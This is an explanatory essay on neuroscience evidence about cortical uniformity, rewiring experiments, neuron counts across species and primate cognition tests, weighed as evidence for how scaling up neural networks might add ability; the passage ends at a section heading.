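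Byrnes believes in cortical uniformity, partly because there are intermediate forms between different kinds of cortex. Most human cortex has six layers and some older parts have three, with a range of forms in between. Two unrelated computer programs could not blend like this, because the halfway versions would not work, but an artificial network can keep learning while an engineer gradually shrinks one of its parts. This is a good argument that the different kinds of cortex have related designs, though related designs may still differ in what they learn well. Byrnes's main reason for confidence is that these assumptions keep leading to satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain, but it is hard for anyone else to check this.

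Nobody has established what the common algorithm would be. Engineers train artificial networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Byrnes doubts that neurons can do this through many layers, and considers the exact method impossible for them. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, a textbook by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, presents a more optimistic view and describes longstanding proposals for how neurons could do something equivalent.

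### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the ferret experiments. Signals from the eyes and ears pass through separate relay stations in the thalamus, deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which was done on newborn animals and left the cortex itself untouched. The experimenters damaged one of the normal targets of the optic nerve and cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory relay. Fibres from the eye then grew into the vacant relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex along its usual route.

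In normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons usually have similar preferred angles, and in spots called pinwheels, the preferred angles rotate around a central point. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested whether rewired auditory cortex develops the same arrangement. They imaged activity in four rewired ferrets and three normal ones, recorded from single cells, and used a dye to trace connections within the cortex.

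| Measure | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response of single cells to visual patterns (pulses per second) | 14.2 | 13.7 | not recorded |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | no visual response |
| Patches of connected cells around each dye injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Length of the connected area (millimetres) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

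Individual cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as cells in normal visual cortex, but their layout was only partly like that of visual cortex. Pinwheels were a quarter as dense as usual, and the regions that responded most to a single angle were larger and less regular. The input evidently changed the cortex a great deal, but something about the original tissue or the surgery kept it from fully matching visual cortex.

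Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested what the animals perceived, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left for a light shown to the normal side and right for a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, though they should have gone right if they experienced the light as a sound.

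The ferrets responded in this way even after the experimenters destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, but they stopped responding to the light when the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), a review that disputes most evidence of this kind, accepts that the rewired cortex guided the behaviour. The ferrets could also tell stripes of different widths apart, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

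Cannell says that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. Sur was more cautious, telling Reuters that other areas could take over vision "in principle, but not in practice" after damage to the visual cortex, according to Bioprocess Online (2000). Mao and Pallas (2012) also found that visual inputs compromised the auditory cortex's tuning and layout.

The experiments are good evidence that two sensory areas share a learning procedure, but they don't show whether the areas used for language or planning share it. They also provide no evidence that a bigger cortex learns more, because the surgery didn't enlarge the ferrets' cortex.

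### The visual cortex of blind people

People blind from birth have a large amount of cortex that gets no input from the eyes. In the 1990s, researchers found that their primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes in sighted people, was active when they read Braille. Later studies reported activity there during language, arithmetic and memory tasks. Some blind people can also navigate around obstacles by clicking and listening to the echoes. Cannell cites a 2011 study by Thaler and colleagues in which these people processed the echoes mainly in "visual" cortex.

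Activity alone doesn't show that the area contributes anything, so researchers also disrupted it with magnetic pulses through the skull. Pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made reading Braille. In another study, such pulses interfered with blind people's processing of word meanings. If the visual cortex does help with word meanings, that would be more impressive than the ferret result, because language differs from vision much more than hearing does.

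Makin and Krakauer give two reasons for caution about the Braille result. First, the pulses disrupted reading more when the researchers aimed them at the visual cortex than when they aimed them at the area for touch in the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex only assists with touch. Second, the effects of repeated pulses spread beyond the target, so the disruption may have happened elsewhere. Makin and Krakauer also consider the evidence for language and memory in the primary visual cortex inconclusive, because the tasks differ in too many ways at once.

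### Language without a left temporal lobe

The left temporal lobe contains some of the main language areas. *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov et al., 2022) describes EG, a woman who has had no left temporal lobe since around birth, probably because of a stroke. She found out at 25, when doctors scanned her brain during treatment for depression. She has a graduate degree and learned Russian as an adult. On a short intelligence test she scored 130 on the verbal part and 122 overall. *Woman with no left temporal lobe developed a language network* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that her sister has no right temporal lobe and no symptoms.

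The team scanned EG's brain while she read sentences and strings of made-up words. Areas that respond more to the sentences are probably processing language. Her right hemisphere had a full language network, comparable to the left-hemisphere networks of 145 other people. That finding alone adds little to what the hemispherectomy cases already show.

The result for her left frontal lobe is more informative. This lobe is intact and in most people contains language areas, but in EG it did not respond to language in either of two sessions three years apart. It did respond normally to hard arithmetic problems. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas need the temporal ones to develop. This suggests that what an area learns depends on the input it gets from neighbouring areas, as the uniform-cortex hypothesis predicts. However, this is a single case, and EG volunteered for research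 because she had an unusual brain and was doing well.

### New functions or old capacities

Makin and Krakauer argue that an area of cortex never really switches to a new function. They would count a change as reorganisation only if the area receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it does not perform in ordinary animals, and thereby changes what the animal can do. In their view, none of the famous studies convincingly meets all three conditions. They argue that existing weak connections get stronger instead, often because a stronger competing input is no longer active.

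One example comes from mice, in which each large whisker has its own small patch of cortex. When researchers destroyed one of these patches, the number of neurons in neighbouring patches that responded to its whisker did not increase. It should have increased if those neurons had taken over the destroyed patch's function. Neurons that already responded to the whisker did begin to respond more strongly, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on it.

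The way researchers draw brain maps can also make it look as if a takeover has happened. A typical map of the hand area colours each spot according to the finger that activates it most, which hides the spot's weaker responses to other fingers. When researchers numbed people's index fingers, the thumb and middle finger seemed to take over the index finger's area. But the researchers got a statistically identical result when they redrew the map from before the anaesthetic without the index finger. The spots had already responded to the neighbouring fingers before the anaesthetic.

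Makin and Krakauer apply the same reasoning to blindness. In blind people, most of the activity from touch and hearing occurs in higher visual areas, many of which respond to those senses in sighted people too. One such area responds to the sight of body parts. In blind people it responds to body parts that they explore by touch, so it still processes the same subject through a different sense. Sighted people who learn Braille by touch also use the "visual" area for written words.

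Children who gain their sight late provide further support. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had been blind from birth. The children could see something immediately and even fell for some common visual illusions, which would be surprising if touch or language had taken over their visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that some of them may have had a little vision before the operation.

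Language after early damage also fits their account. In people with undamaged brains, the right hemisphere responds to language too, though less strongly than the left, so EG's right hemisphere did not have to start from nothing. Most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities, which is some evidence against the idea that any healthy cortex can learn any function, though a stroke can also destroy the connections that spare cortex would need. Cannell also notes that a brain may fail to learn something for lack of capacity, even if its learning procedure is general.

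The ferret experiment is the hardest case for Makin and Krakauer. They accept that the auditory cortex received a new input and developed an orderly map of angles. But they argue that the ferrets only had to show they had detected a light, and auditory cortex already detects signals. This understates the result somewhat, because the animals could also distinguish stripes by width. Makin and Krakauer suggest that the experiment worked because auditory and visual cortex have similar circuits, and add that nobody knows whether it would work in prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning.

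That explanation is still consistent with much of Mountcastle's view. If visual and auditory cortex perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, either could process the other's input without changing how it works. That is enough for the argument from brains to AI. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a new computation. When auditory cortex detects the angle of a line, its computation is new if defined by what it detects, but not if defined by how it works.

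Researchers disagree about how much of the cortex uses a common learning procedure. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the functions of cortical areas are largely fixed at birth, while Cannell thinks people learn all their significant mental skills. The rewiring evidence favours a common procedure in the primary sensory areas, but it is much weaker for the cortex as a whole.

### What the genome builds in

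Areas of the cortex differ in the molecules they contain, the arrangement and shape of their cells, the thickness of their layers and their connections to the rest of the brain. Byrnes cites a 2016 study by Glasser and colleagues that distinguished 180 areas. According to Makin and Krakauer, genes establish these differences, and activity adjusts them early in life. For example, the map of the body in the cortex is largely in place by birth.

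Byrnes treats these differences as settings of a single algorithm, but settings can matter a lot. If evolution tuned each area separately for its usual job, adding cortex without retuning it might help less than it would if the cortex were uniform.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a broader case for innate structure in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Many animals have skills that need little or no practice. Foals walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. On his account, animals learn quickly because their brains start with useful structure that evolved over millions of generations, a process that in AI terms was much of their training.

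Zador and Cannell both start from the fact that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but they draw different conclusions. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits of information. Listing the target of each of 100 trillion synapses, in a brain of 100 billion neurons, would take about 37 bits per synapse, or some 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Cannell concludes that learning has to fill in nearly all the detail, while Zador concludes that the genome contains compact rules for building useful circuits, much as a short program can draw an elaborate pattern. The arithmetic is consistent with both views.

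Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. A newborn animal's skills may come from the brainstem, which has its own circuits for vision and movement. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run. Blumberg and Adolph argue in a 2023 paper that the cortex of a human infant has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and acquires it gradually over the first year and beyond. Even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn. So innate behaviour is not necessarily evidence that the cortex has innate knowledge.

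Byrnes also argues that some wiring is random at the smallest scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals, far too many for the genome to specify each connection. Genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in a comparable structure. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals must learn what those signals mean. This argument is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex, where only some areas have cells of this kind.

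Even the cerebellum seems to have some built-in organisation. Each half exchanges signals mainly with the opposite half of the cortex, and many researchers assumed that it gets its functions from there. *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) tested this in EG and in a 14-year-old girl who was born without a left hemisphere and has no cognitive impairment. EG's cerebellum processed language mainly on the left, the reverse of the usual pattern, as expected because the right half of her cortex handles language. But the right side of her cerebellum also had an area that responded to language and not to a difficult spatial task, even though the left half of her cortex processed no language.

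The girl's pattern of responses on the right side of the cerebellum closely resembled the typical one (correlation 0.72). Her scan compared listening to stories with a resting baseline, so some of the response may reflect listening in general. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cerebellum has some organisation of its own. This is compatible with Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch, which allows an innate layout, but harder to reconcile with the idea that inputs from the cortex determine everything.

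### Whether extra cortex brings extra ability

Cannell observes that a small universal learning machine is in theory as general as one the size of a planet, though size matters in practice. Byrnes thinks a system that learns from scratch would "probably" work better if it were scaled up. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither comes from the rewiring experiments.

Deaf cats come closest to a test of whether more cortex brings more ability, because they may use cortex that normally handles hearing for vision. Makin and Krakauer describe a study that compared three deaf cats with three hearing ones on a wide range of visual tests. The deaf cats did better on two of them, locating lights at the edge of their view and detecting motion. When the researchers cooled parts of the higher auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily, the deaf cats performed like the hearing ones, so in this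 case the extra cortex seems to have brought extra ability.

The gain was narrow, though, and another study found none. Its three cats, deafened at eight days old, were no better than hearing cats at locating lights. Yet cooling one of their auditory areas nearly abolished this ability on the opposite side, so they had come to depend on that area for the task. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect vision in either study.

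Other apparent gains in territory bring no clear benefit. People who lose a finger do not develop a sharper sense of touch in the fingers next to it. When one eye is covered early in life, most neurons in the visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, yet there is no clear evidence that this eye sees better. Blind people often have a finer sense of touch than sighted people, but they also practise far more. If Makin and Krakauer are right, the fingers and the uncovered eye never really acquired new cortex, so their lack of improvement is little evidence of what more cortex would do.

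All these cases also involve reassigning tissue within a brain of fixed size, and the tests measure simple perception. An animal that grows a larger cortex from the start can enlarge many areas together, along with the connections between them.

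## What evolution changes when it makes a brain bigger

Large brains have evolved several times, including in primates, elephants and whales. Comparing these animals is a fair test of the effect of extra size only if evolution mainly added more of the same cortex, without changing the cells, the wiring or the proportions of the parts. Brain weight doesn't show whether this happened, because neurons vary greatly in size, so researchers had to find a way to count them.

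### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Neurons are spread unevenly through the brain, so counting them in a few thin slices and multiplying up can give very wrong answers. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that avoids the problem by first turning the tissue into an even liquid. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it on half of a whale's brain, in four steps:

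1. They cut the tissue into blocks, 148 of them from the cortex, and weighed each one.
2. They ground each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei is the number of cells.
3. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, shook the liquid and counted the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope. Multiplying the average concentration by the total volume gave the number of cells in the block.
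4. They added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells. Checking at least 500 nuclei told them what share of the cells were neurons.

Suppose a block yields 50 millilitres of liquid with two million nuclei per millilitre, and 40% of the nuclei carry NeuN. The block then had 100 million cells, of which 40 million were neurons.

A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of carnivores, treats them as too rare to affect the totals. A bigger limitation is that grinding up the tissue destroys all evidence of the neurons' shapes and connections.

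The counts also come from few brains. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain is an average from four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that these four brains vary so much that they only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84, and its data give an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody knows why the two ranges barely meet. Goriely objects to building scaling laws on such numbers. The objection is fair for small differences, such as whether humans fall exactly on a trend line, but an error of 30% hardly matters when one brain has a thousand times as many neurons as another.

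### Two ways to build a bigger brain

Herculano-Houzel's group counted neurons in dozens of species and found that brain mass and neuron number are related by a power law,

M = c × N^b

Here M is the mass of the brain, N is its number of neurons, and c and b are constants that differ between groups of animals. If b is 1, a brain with ten times the neurons weighs ten times as much. If b is greater than 1, mass grows faster than the number of neurons, because the average neuron gets bigger and *neuron density*, the number of neurons per unit of mass, falls.

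Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives an exponent of about 1.5 for rodents, though some summaries give 1.6, and about 1.0 for primates. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* found 1.45 in the elephant's smaller relatives, so primates seem to be the unusual group. The contrast is clearer in the cortex alone. The table combines the 2013 figures with later ones from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues.

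| Group | Exponent for the whole brain | Exponent for the cortex | Increase in cortex mass for ten times the cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 1.5 | 1.7 | 50-fold |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | 1.3 | 1.8 | 59-fold |
| Insectivores (such as shrews and moles) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 40-fold |
| Primates | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 10- to 12-fold |

By the rodent rule, a rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms, about the mass of a human brain, would have only 12 billion neurons. To reach the human count of 86 billion, it would need 86/12, or about 7.2, times as many. With an exponent of 1.5, its mass would grow by a factor of 7.2^1.5, or about 19, to roughly 29 kilograms. With an exponent of 1.6, it would weigh about 35 kilograms.

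The largest living rodent, the capybara, has a brain of only about 76 grams, so the example extrapolates the rule nearly 400-fold beyond any living rodent. The estimate also depends on which animals are included in the fit. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues pooled many non-primate mammals and got an exponent of 1.29 for the whole brain, which would put the 86-billion-neuron brain at only about 7 kilograms. Most of a brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, for which *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports an exponent of only about 1.3 in most non-primates. The result for the cortex is more robust. By the pooled rule, a non-primate cortex with the human number of neurons, about 16 billion, would weigh around 20 kilograms, compared with about 1.2 kilograms in a person.

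The primate advantage appears even at moderate brain sizes. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain is smaller than a capybara's but has more than three times as many neurons in the cortex. In a published discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow writer on AI forecasting, Carl Shulman takes this as evidence that primates gained better "hardware" rather than better "software". In AI terms, their ancestors evolved a more efficient way to build a large network, but not necessarily a better learning algorithm. If he is right, comparing species by brain mass is misleading, but comparing them by neuron number might still be informative.

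### The human brain as a scaled-up primate brain

The human brain is about seven times heavier than expected for a mammal of our body mass, and three times heavier than expected for a primate. Herculano-Houzel argues that comparing brain size with body size is misleading, because bodies can evolve to be much larger or smaller without much change in the brain. Gorillas' brains, for example, may look small only because their bodies are unusually large.

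Compared with other primate brains, the human brain looks ordinary. According to Herculano-Houzel, it has about as many neurons as expected for a generic primate brain of its size, and about one non-neuronal cell per neuron, as in other primates. The cortex makes up about four-fifths of the brain's mass but has only about a fifth of its neurons, a share similar to that in most mammals. Even the frontal lobe, which people often regard as the seat of human intelligence, may be only about as big as it would be in a great ape with a brain of our size, according to studies cited in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024).

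Humans have no more cortical neurons than the primate trend predicts for their brain mass, and may have fewer. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues list an equation for primates that predicts 24.5 billion for a human brain, but the measured figure is 16.3 billion, a third lower. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three sets of counts, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, all below that prediction.

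Herculano-Houzel goes further and suggests that humans outdo other animals only because we have the most neurons. Neuron counts can't establish this, because they show only that human brains follow the same rule for packing in neurons as other primate brains, and two brains can follow that rule but be wired differently. If she is right, though, animals with much bigger brains but less ability should not have more neurons than we do, which researchers can test.

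### Elephants

In the 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that the human brain would have more neurons than any other animal's. A year later, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that the brain of one African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain.

However, 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. The team suggests that the extra neurons help control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex has more than twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

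The team concluded that cognition depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, where humans still have the most. That is plausible, given what the cortex does. But the team had earlier proposed counting the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that measure the elephant has far more neurons than humans. Because the researchers dropped the cerebellum after seeing the result, the elephant supports their theory less than a successful prediction would have.

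### Whales and dolphins

Researchers disagree much more about whales. Earlier teams estimated cortical neurons by stereology, counting cells in small frames placed on thin slices and extrapolating. They got about 13 billion for the minke whale, 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion for the pilot whale, a large dolphin. If the pilot whale figure is right, pilot whales have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people, so the number of cortical neurons can't explain why humans are cleverer.

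Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted only 3.2 billion neurons in their minke whale's cortex, close to the 3.4 billion that the non-primate rule predicts for a cortex of that mass. They attribute the older figure to thin sampling, because the earlier team examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, or less than one per frame by the newer team's estimate. The two teams found fairly similar numbers of other cells, so the newer method was probably not losing nuclei in general.

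The new count is more convincing, but it doesn't settle the question. Sparse sampling makes an estimate unreliable, but it doesn't obviously explain why several whale counts would all be too high. An older direct count in the fin whale found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, the tissue that contains most cortical neurons. That is nearly three times the minke whale's 2,367, though still within the range that the non-primate rule allows. The new study also used only one animal, and Herculano-Houzel, whose theory it tests, co-wrote it. For other whales and dolphins, the team only predicted cortical neuron counts from brain mass, including 3.0 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, 4.7 billion for the killer whale and 5.1 billion for the blue whale.

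The table shows that brain mass is a poor predictor of the number of cortical neurons across animals from different groups. The neuron figures are counts made with the nucleus method, except for the chimpanzee's, which is a range that also includes results from other methods.

| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | Cortical neurons (billions) | Cortical neurons per gram of brain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
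| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6 to 7 | 13 to 16 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | 11 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

A baboon has almost as many cortical neurons as a minke whale, in a brain with a seventeenth of the mass. Neuron density also falls in larger primate brains, but only by about 40% from the rhesus monkey to the human, whose brain has nearly 16 times the mass.

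### Birds

Parrots and songbirds, which include crows, pack neurons even more tightly than primates do. *Bird brains* describes counts by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found about twice as many neurons in these birds' brains as in primate brains of similar size. The likely reason is that extra weight makes flying harder.

Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* compares the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the bird forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, with the number in the cerebellum. For each neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds 0.98 and other birds 0.7. Mammals have about 0.26 in the cortex.

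According to *NSF Workshop Report*, cells in the bird pallium form clusters instead of the six layers found in the mammalian cortex, though parts of the pallium have circuits that resemble the cortex's columns. Crows, with brains of around ten grams, can do some things that people once thought only apes could do. This suggests that having many neurons in the forebrain is useful even without a mammalian cortex, so some lessons from brains may apply across different designs. But crows and monkeys differ in both brain design and neuron number, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

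### Whether brain parts grow together

Evolution could enlarge a brain through a simple change in development, or it might have to adjust each part. Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995). They found that the size of the whole brain largely predicts the size of its parts, except for those that process smell.

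They traced this to the order in which neurons form before birth, which is much the same across mammals. Precursor cells multiply by dividing, so if development lasts longer, parts whose neurons form late, such as the cortex, have time for extra rounds of division and end up disproportionately large. An animal that needed to be better at one task might therefore have evolved a larger brain overall and gained a much bigger cortex as a by-product.

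Other researchers think evolution can enlarge particular systems separately, an idea known as mosaic evolution. Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued in 2000 that brain parts which work together tend to change size together, even after accounting for change in the rest of the brain. They also found that primates and insectivores differ in how large the cortex is relative to other parts. Both sides can accept that bigger brains have bigger parts, but they disagree about whether the differences in part size that overall brain size doesn't explain are minor or are where much of the adaptation happened.

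Neuron counts provide evidence for both views. Across most mammals, the cerebellum gains about four neurons for each one the cortex gains. The elephant, the brown bear (37 cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron) and the minke whale (17) are exceptions. Groups also differ in how fast the cortex gains neurons relative to the brainstem and other deep structures. The exponents that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report imply that when those structures have ten times as many neurons, the cortex has about 29 times as many in primates, carnivores and most hoofed mammals, but only about 16 times as many in rodents, insectivores and the elephant's group.

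Coordinated growth is the more convenient finding for forecasters because a single change that enlarges every part of the brain resembles making an artificial network bigger without redesigning it. The exceptions show that evolution could also adjust the proportions, and an animal's abilities may reflect those adjustments as well as the total size of its brain.

### From mouse to human with the same cortex

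In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (2020), the mathematician David Mumford argues that the cortex's design scales. The cortex has about 13 million neurons in a mouse and about 16 billion in a human, over 1,200 times as many, with "hardly any changes at all" in its design. It keeps the same six layers, the same main type of cell and the same links to the thalamus. Mumford points out that companies and other human organisations, by contrast, usually need radical reorganisation when they grow by a large factor. He sees a parallel to the cortex in artificial networks, where the same basic training method works for a classroom demonstration with 12 parameters and for the language model GPT-3, with 175 billion.

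Mumford allows some exceptions. Humans have a uniquely large prefrontal lobe and a few unusual neurons called von Economo cells, and whales have simplified layers. (The studies that Mahon cites dispute whether the human frontal lobe is larger than expected.)

Karbowski's *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex* lists features that stay roughly constant across mammals, including the density of synapses, the balance between excitatory and inhibitory synapses, and the size of cortical modules. Karbowski infers that brains of different sizes use much the same local mechanisms and may differ mainly in how distant parts connect. The list also includes the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex, which researchers used to think was the same in every mammal, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give about 80,000 for humans and 11,000 for the elephant.

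Mumford's observation is good evidence that the cortex tolerates growth, but anatomy alone can't tell us how much ability the extra neurons add.

### What does change

The review by Mahon also finds a shared basic plan, but describes several differences that could affect what a cortex can do.

Small-brained mammals have only about 10 to 15 distinct cortical areas, mostly for sensing and movement. Humans have about 180, many of which combine information from several senses.

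Gene-activity studies found that the deeper part of the human cortex's third layer contains two subtypes of neuron that seem to be absent in mice.

In one region of the temporal lobe, neurons have an average of about 2,160 synapses each in macaques, 2,885 in chimpanzees, 3,550 in gorillas and 4,850 in humans.

A neuron receives most of its signals through branches called dendrites. In the upper layers of the frontal and temporal cortex, a human neuron's dendrites are more branched than a mouse neuron's and about three times as long in total. In the primary visual cortex, human and mouse dendrites don't differ in this way.

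In primates, the prefrontal cortex enlarged together with the parts of the cerebellum that receive its signals and the pathway connecting them, according to work that Herculano-Houzel cites.

Not all of these differences are changes in design. Doubling the number of units in every layer of a standard artificial network also doubles the connections each unit receives, but we would still call it the same architecture. More synapses per neuron may likewise be part of a brain getting bigger. New cell types and extra areas are harder to explain by size alone, although areas might multiply simply because a larger cortex has room to specialise. The longer dendrites in frontal regions suggest that evolution, or the different inputs these regions receive, changed some parts of the cortex more than others.

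Counting synapses instead of neurons also complicates the comparison with AI. Mahon reports that synapse density varies about fourfold among mammals, with little relation to brain size. If the elephant's density is similar to ours, its larger cortex should have more synapses than a human cortex, despite having a third as many neurons. A forecaster who equates synapses with parameters would then have to explain why elephants aren't smarter than humans. Individual synapses may contribute less in an elephant's brain, or intelligence may be less useful to an animal with its body and way of life. But density varies enough among mammals that the elephant cortex could instead have fewer synapses than ours, and nobody has counted the synapses in a whole elephant cortex.

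### How clean the experiment was

A mouse and a human have different senses, bodies, diets and amounts of time to learn, unlike the networks that developers train to fit a scaling law. According to Mahon, the burst of synapse formation around birth lasts about two weeks in rats, four months in macaques and three years in humans. An animal with a larger brain and a longer childhood has more experience to learn from, so an increase in ability could come from brain size, learning time or both.

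Breeding experiments come closer to changing size alone. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that breeding fish for bigger brains increased their number of neurons, and breeding for smaller brains reduced it. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, guppies with more neurons performed better, but laboratory mice with more neurons did not. However, fish lack a mammalian cortex, and the changes in brain size from selective breeding are small compared with the differences between species.

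Primates offer the best compromise between a wide range of brain sizes and a common design, because their similar cortices and rules for packing neurons avoid the largest distortions. The number of cortical neurons rises nearly tenfold from a rhesus monkey to a human, far less than the thousandfold range from mouse to human. If synapses per neuron rise across the whole cortex as they do in the temporal lobe, the total number of synapses rises about 21-fold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The same gain in ability would then look about a third larger per tenfold increase in neurons than per tenfold increase in synapses.

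## Whether animals with bigger brains solve problems better

To find out how much ability a bigger brain brings, researchers give many species the same problems. Species with bigger brains often do better, but researchers disagree about which measure of the brain matters, and many of the tests rank species without showing how much their abilities differ.

### Correcting for the size of the body

Big animals generally have big brains. Biologists long assumed that a large body needs a large brain to run it, so only the surplus is available for thinking. The usual measure of this surplus is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which the anthropologist Schoenemann defines as a species' brain size divided by the average for mammals of the same body size. An animal with a 200-gram brain has an EQ of 2 if mammals of its size average 100 grams. Humans score between 5 and 7, depending on which mammals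 are included in the average. Schoenemann adds that nobody knows what differences in EQ mean for behaviour.

One problem with EQ is that it can rise while a species' brain shrinks. DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, point out that marmosets and their relatives have large brains for their bodies because their bodies shrank faster than their brains. Another problem is that different methods of correcting for body size favour different explanations of how primate intelligence evolved, as *Comparative tests of primate cognition* (2000) shows.

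Absolute brain size or neuron number would be more convenient for comparisons with AI, because an artificial network has no body size to correct for.

### Primates in the laboratory

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, pooled decades of experiments on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species, such as macaques). They sorted the experiments into nine kinds of problem and 30 procedures, and ranked the genera within each procedure. In one procedure, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques had to work a piece of food off a bent wire. In another, two chimpanzees and two macaques watched someone hide food in one container of each of eight pairs, then had to remember which containers held it. The chimpanzees chose correctly 87% of the time and the macaques 61%.

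The team then fitted a statistical model to the rankings:

Z = θ + η + ε

Here Z is a genus's score in a given procedure, with lower scores being better. θ is the part of the score that comes from general ability, η is the part that comes from any special talent or weakness for that kind of problem, and ε is random error. If primates had separate abilities that evolved independently, some values of η should have been large, but none differed reliably from zero. General ability did differ between genera, and the great apes clearly outperformed the other groups.

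DeCasien and colleagues doubt that such results reveal one general ability. Each brain network serves several functions, and each function affects performance on several tests, so scores can rise together without a single cause. That is a fair reason not to call θ "intelligence", but a forecaster mainly needs to know whether bigger-brained primates do better across many problems, whatever the reason.

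Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* describes the 2007 follow-up, in which Deaner and a larger team tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted the general-ability scores. The absolute size of the brain and of the cortex predicted them well, and about equally, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. Deaner still thought that some correction was probably necessary, because otherwise men should score higher than women on IQ tests, and whales and elephants should be smarter than people. The team also lacked data on enough species to settle the question.

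*A farewell to EQ* estimates how large the correction for body size should be, using primate species in which males are much bigger than females. If the sexes are equally intelligent, the males' extra brain tissue must be what a bigger body needs. On this basis, brain size has to rise with body mass to the power of about 0.27, so an animal ten times as heavy needs a brain 1.9 times as large to be equally intelligent. The classic EQ formula uses a power of two-thirds, which would require a brain 4.6 times as large.

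The new correction fits cognitive tests on primates better than EQ does, but it does not solve Deaner's elephant problem. A five-tonne elephant weighs about 70 times as much as a person, so by the 0.27 rule it would need a brain 3.1 times as heavy as ours, or about 4.6 kilograms, to match human intelligence. An African elephant's brain weighs almost exactly that much. The rule is based on primates and may not apply to elephants. Comparing cortical neurons gives a more believable result, since the elephant has only a third as many as we do.

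### Self-control in 36 species

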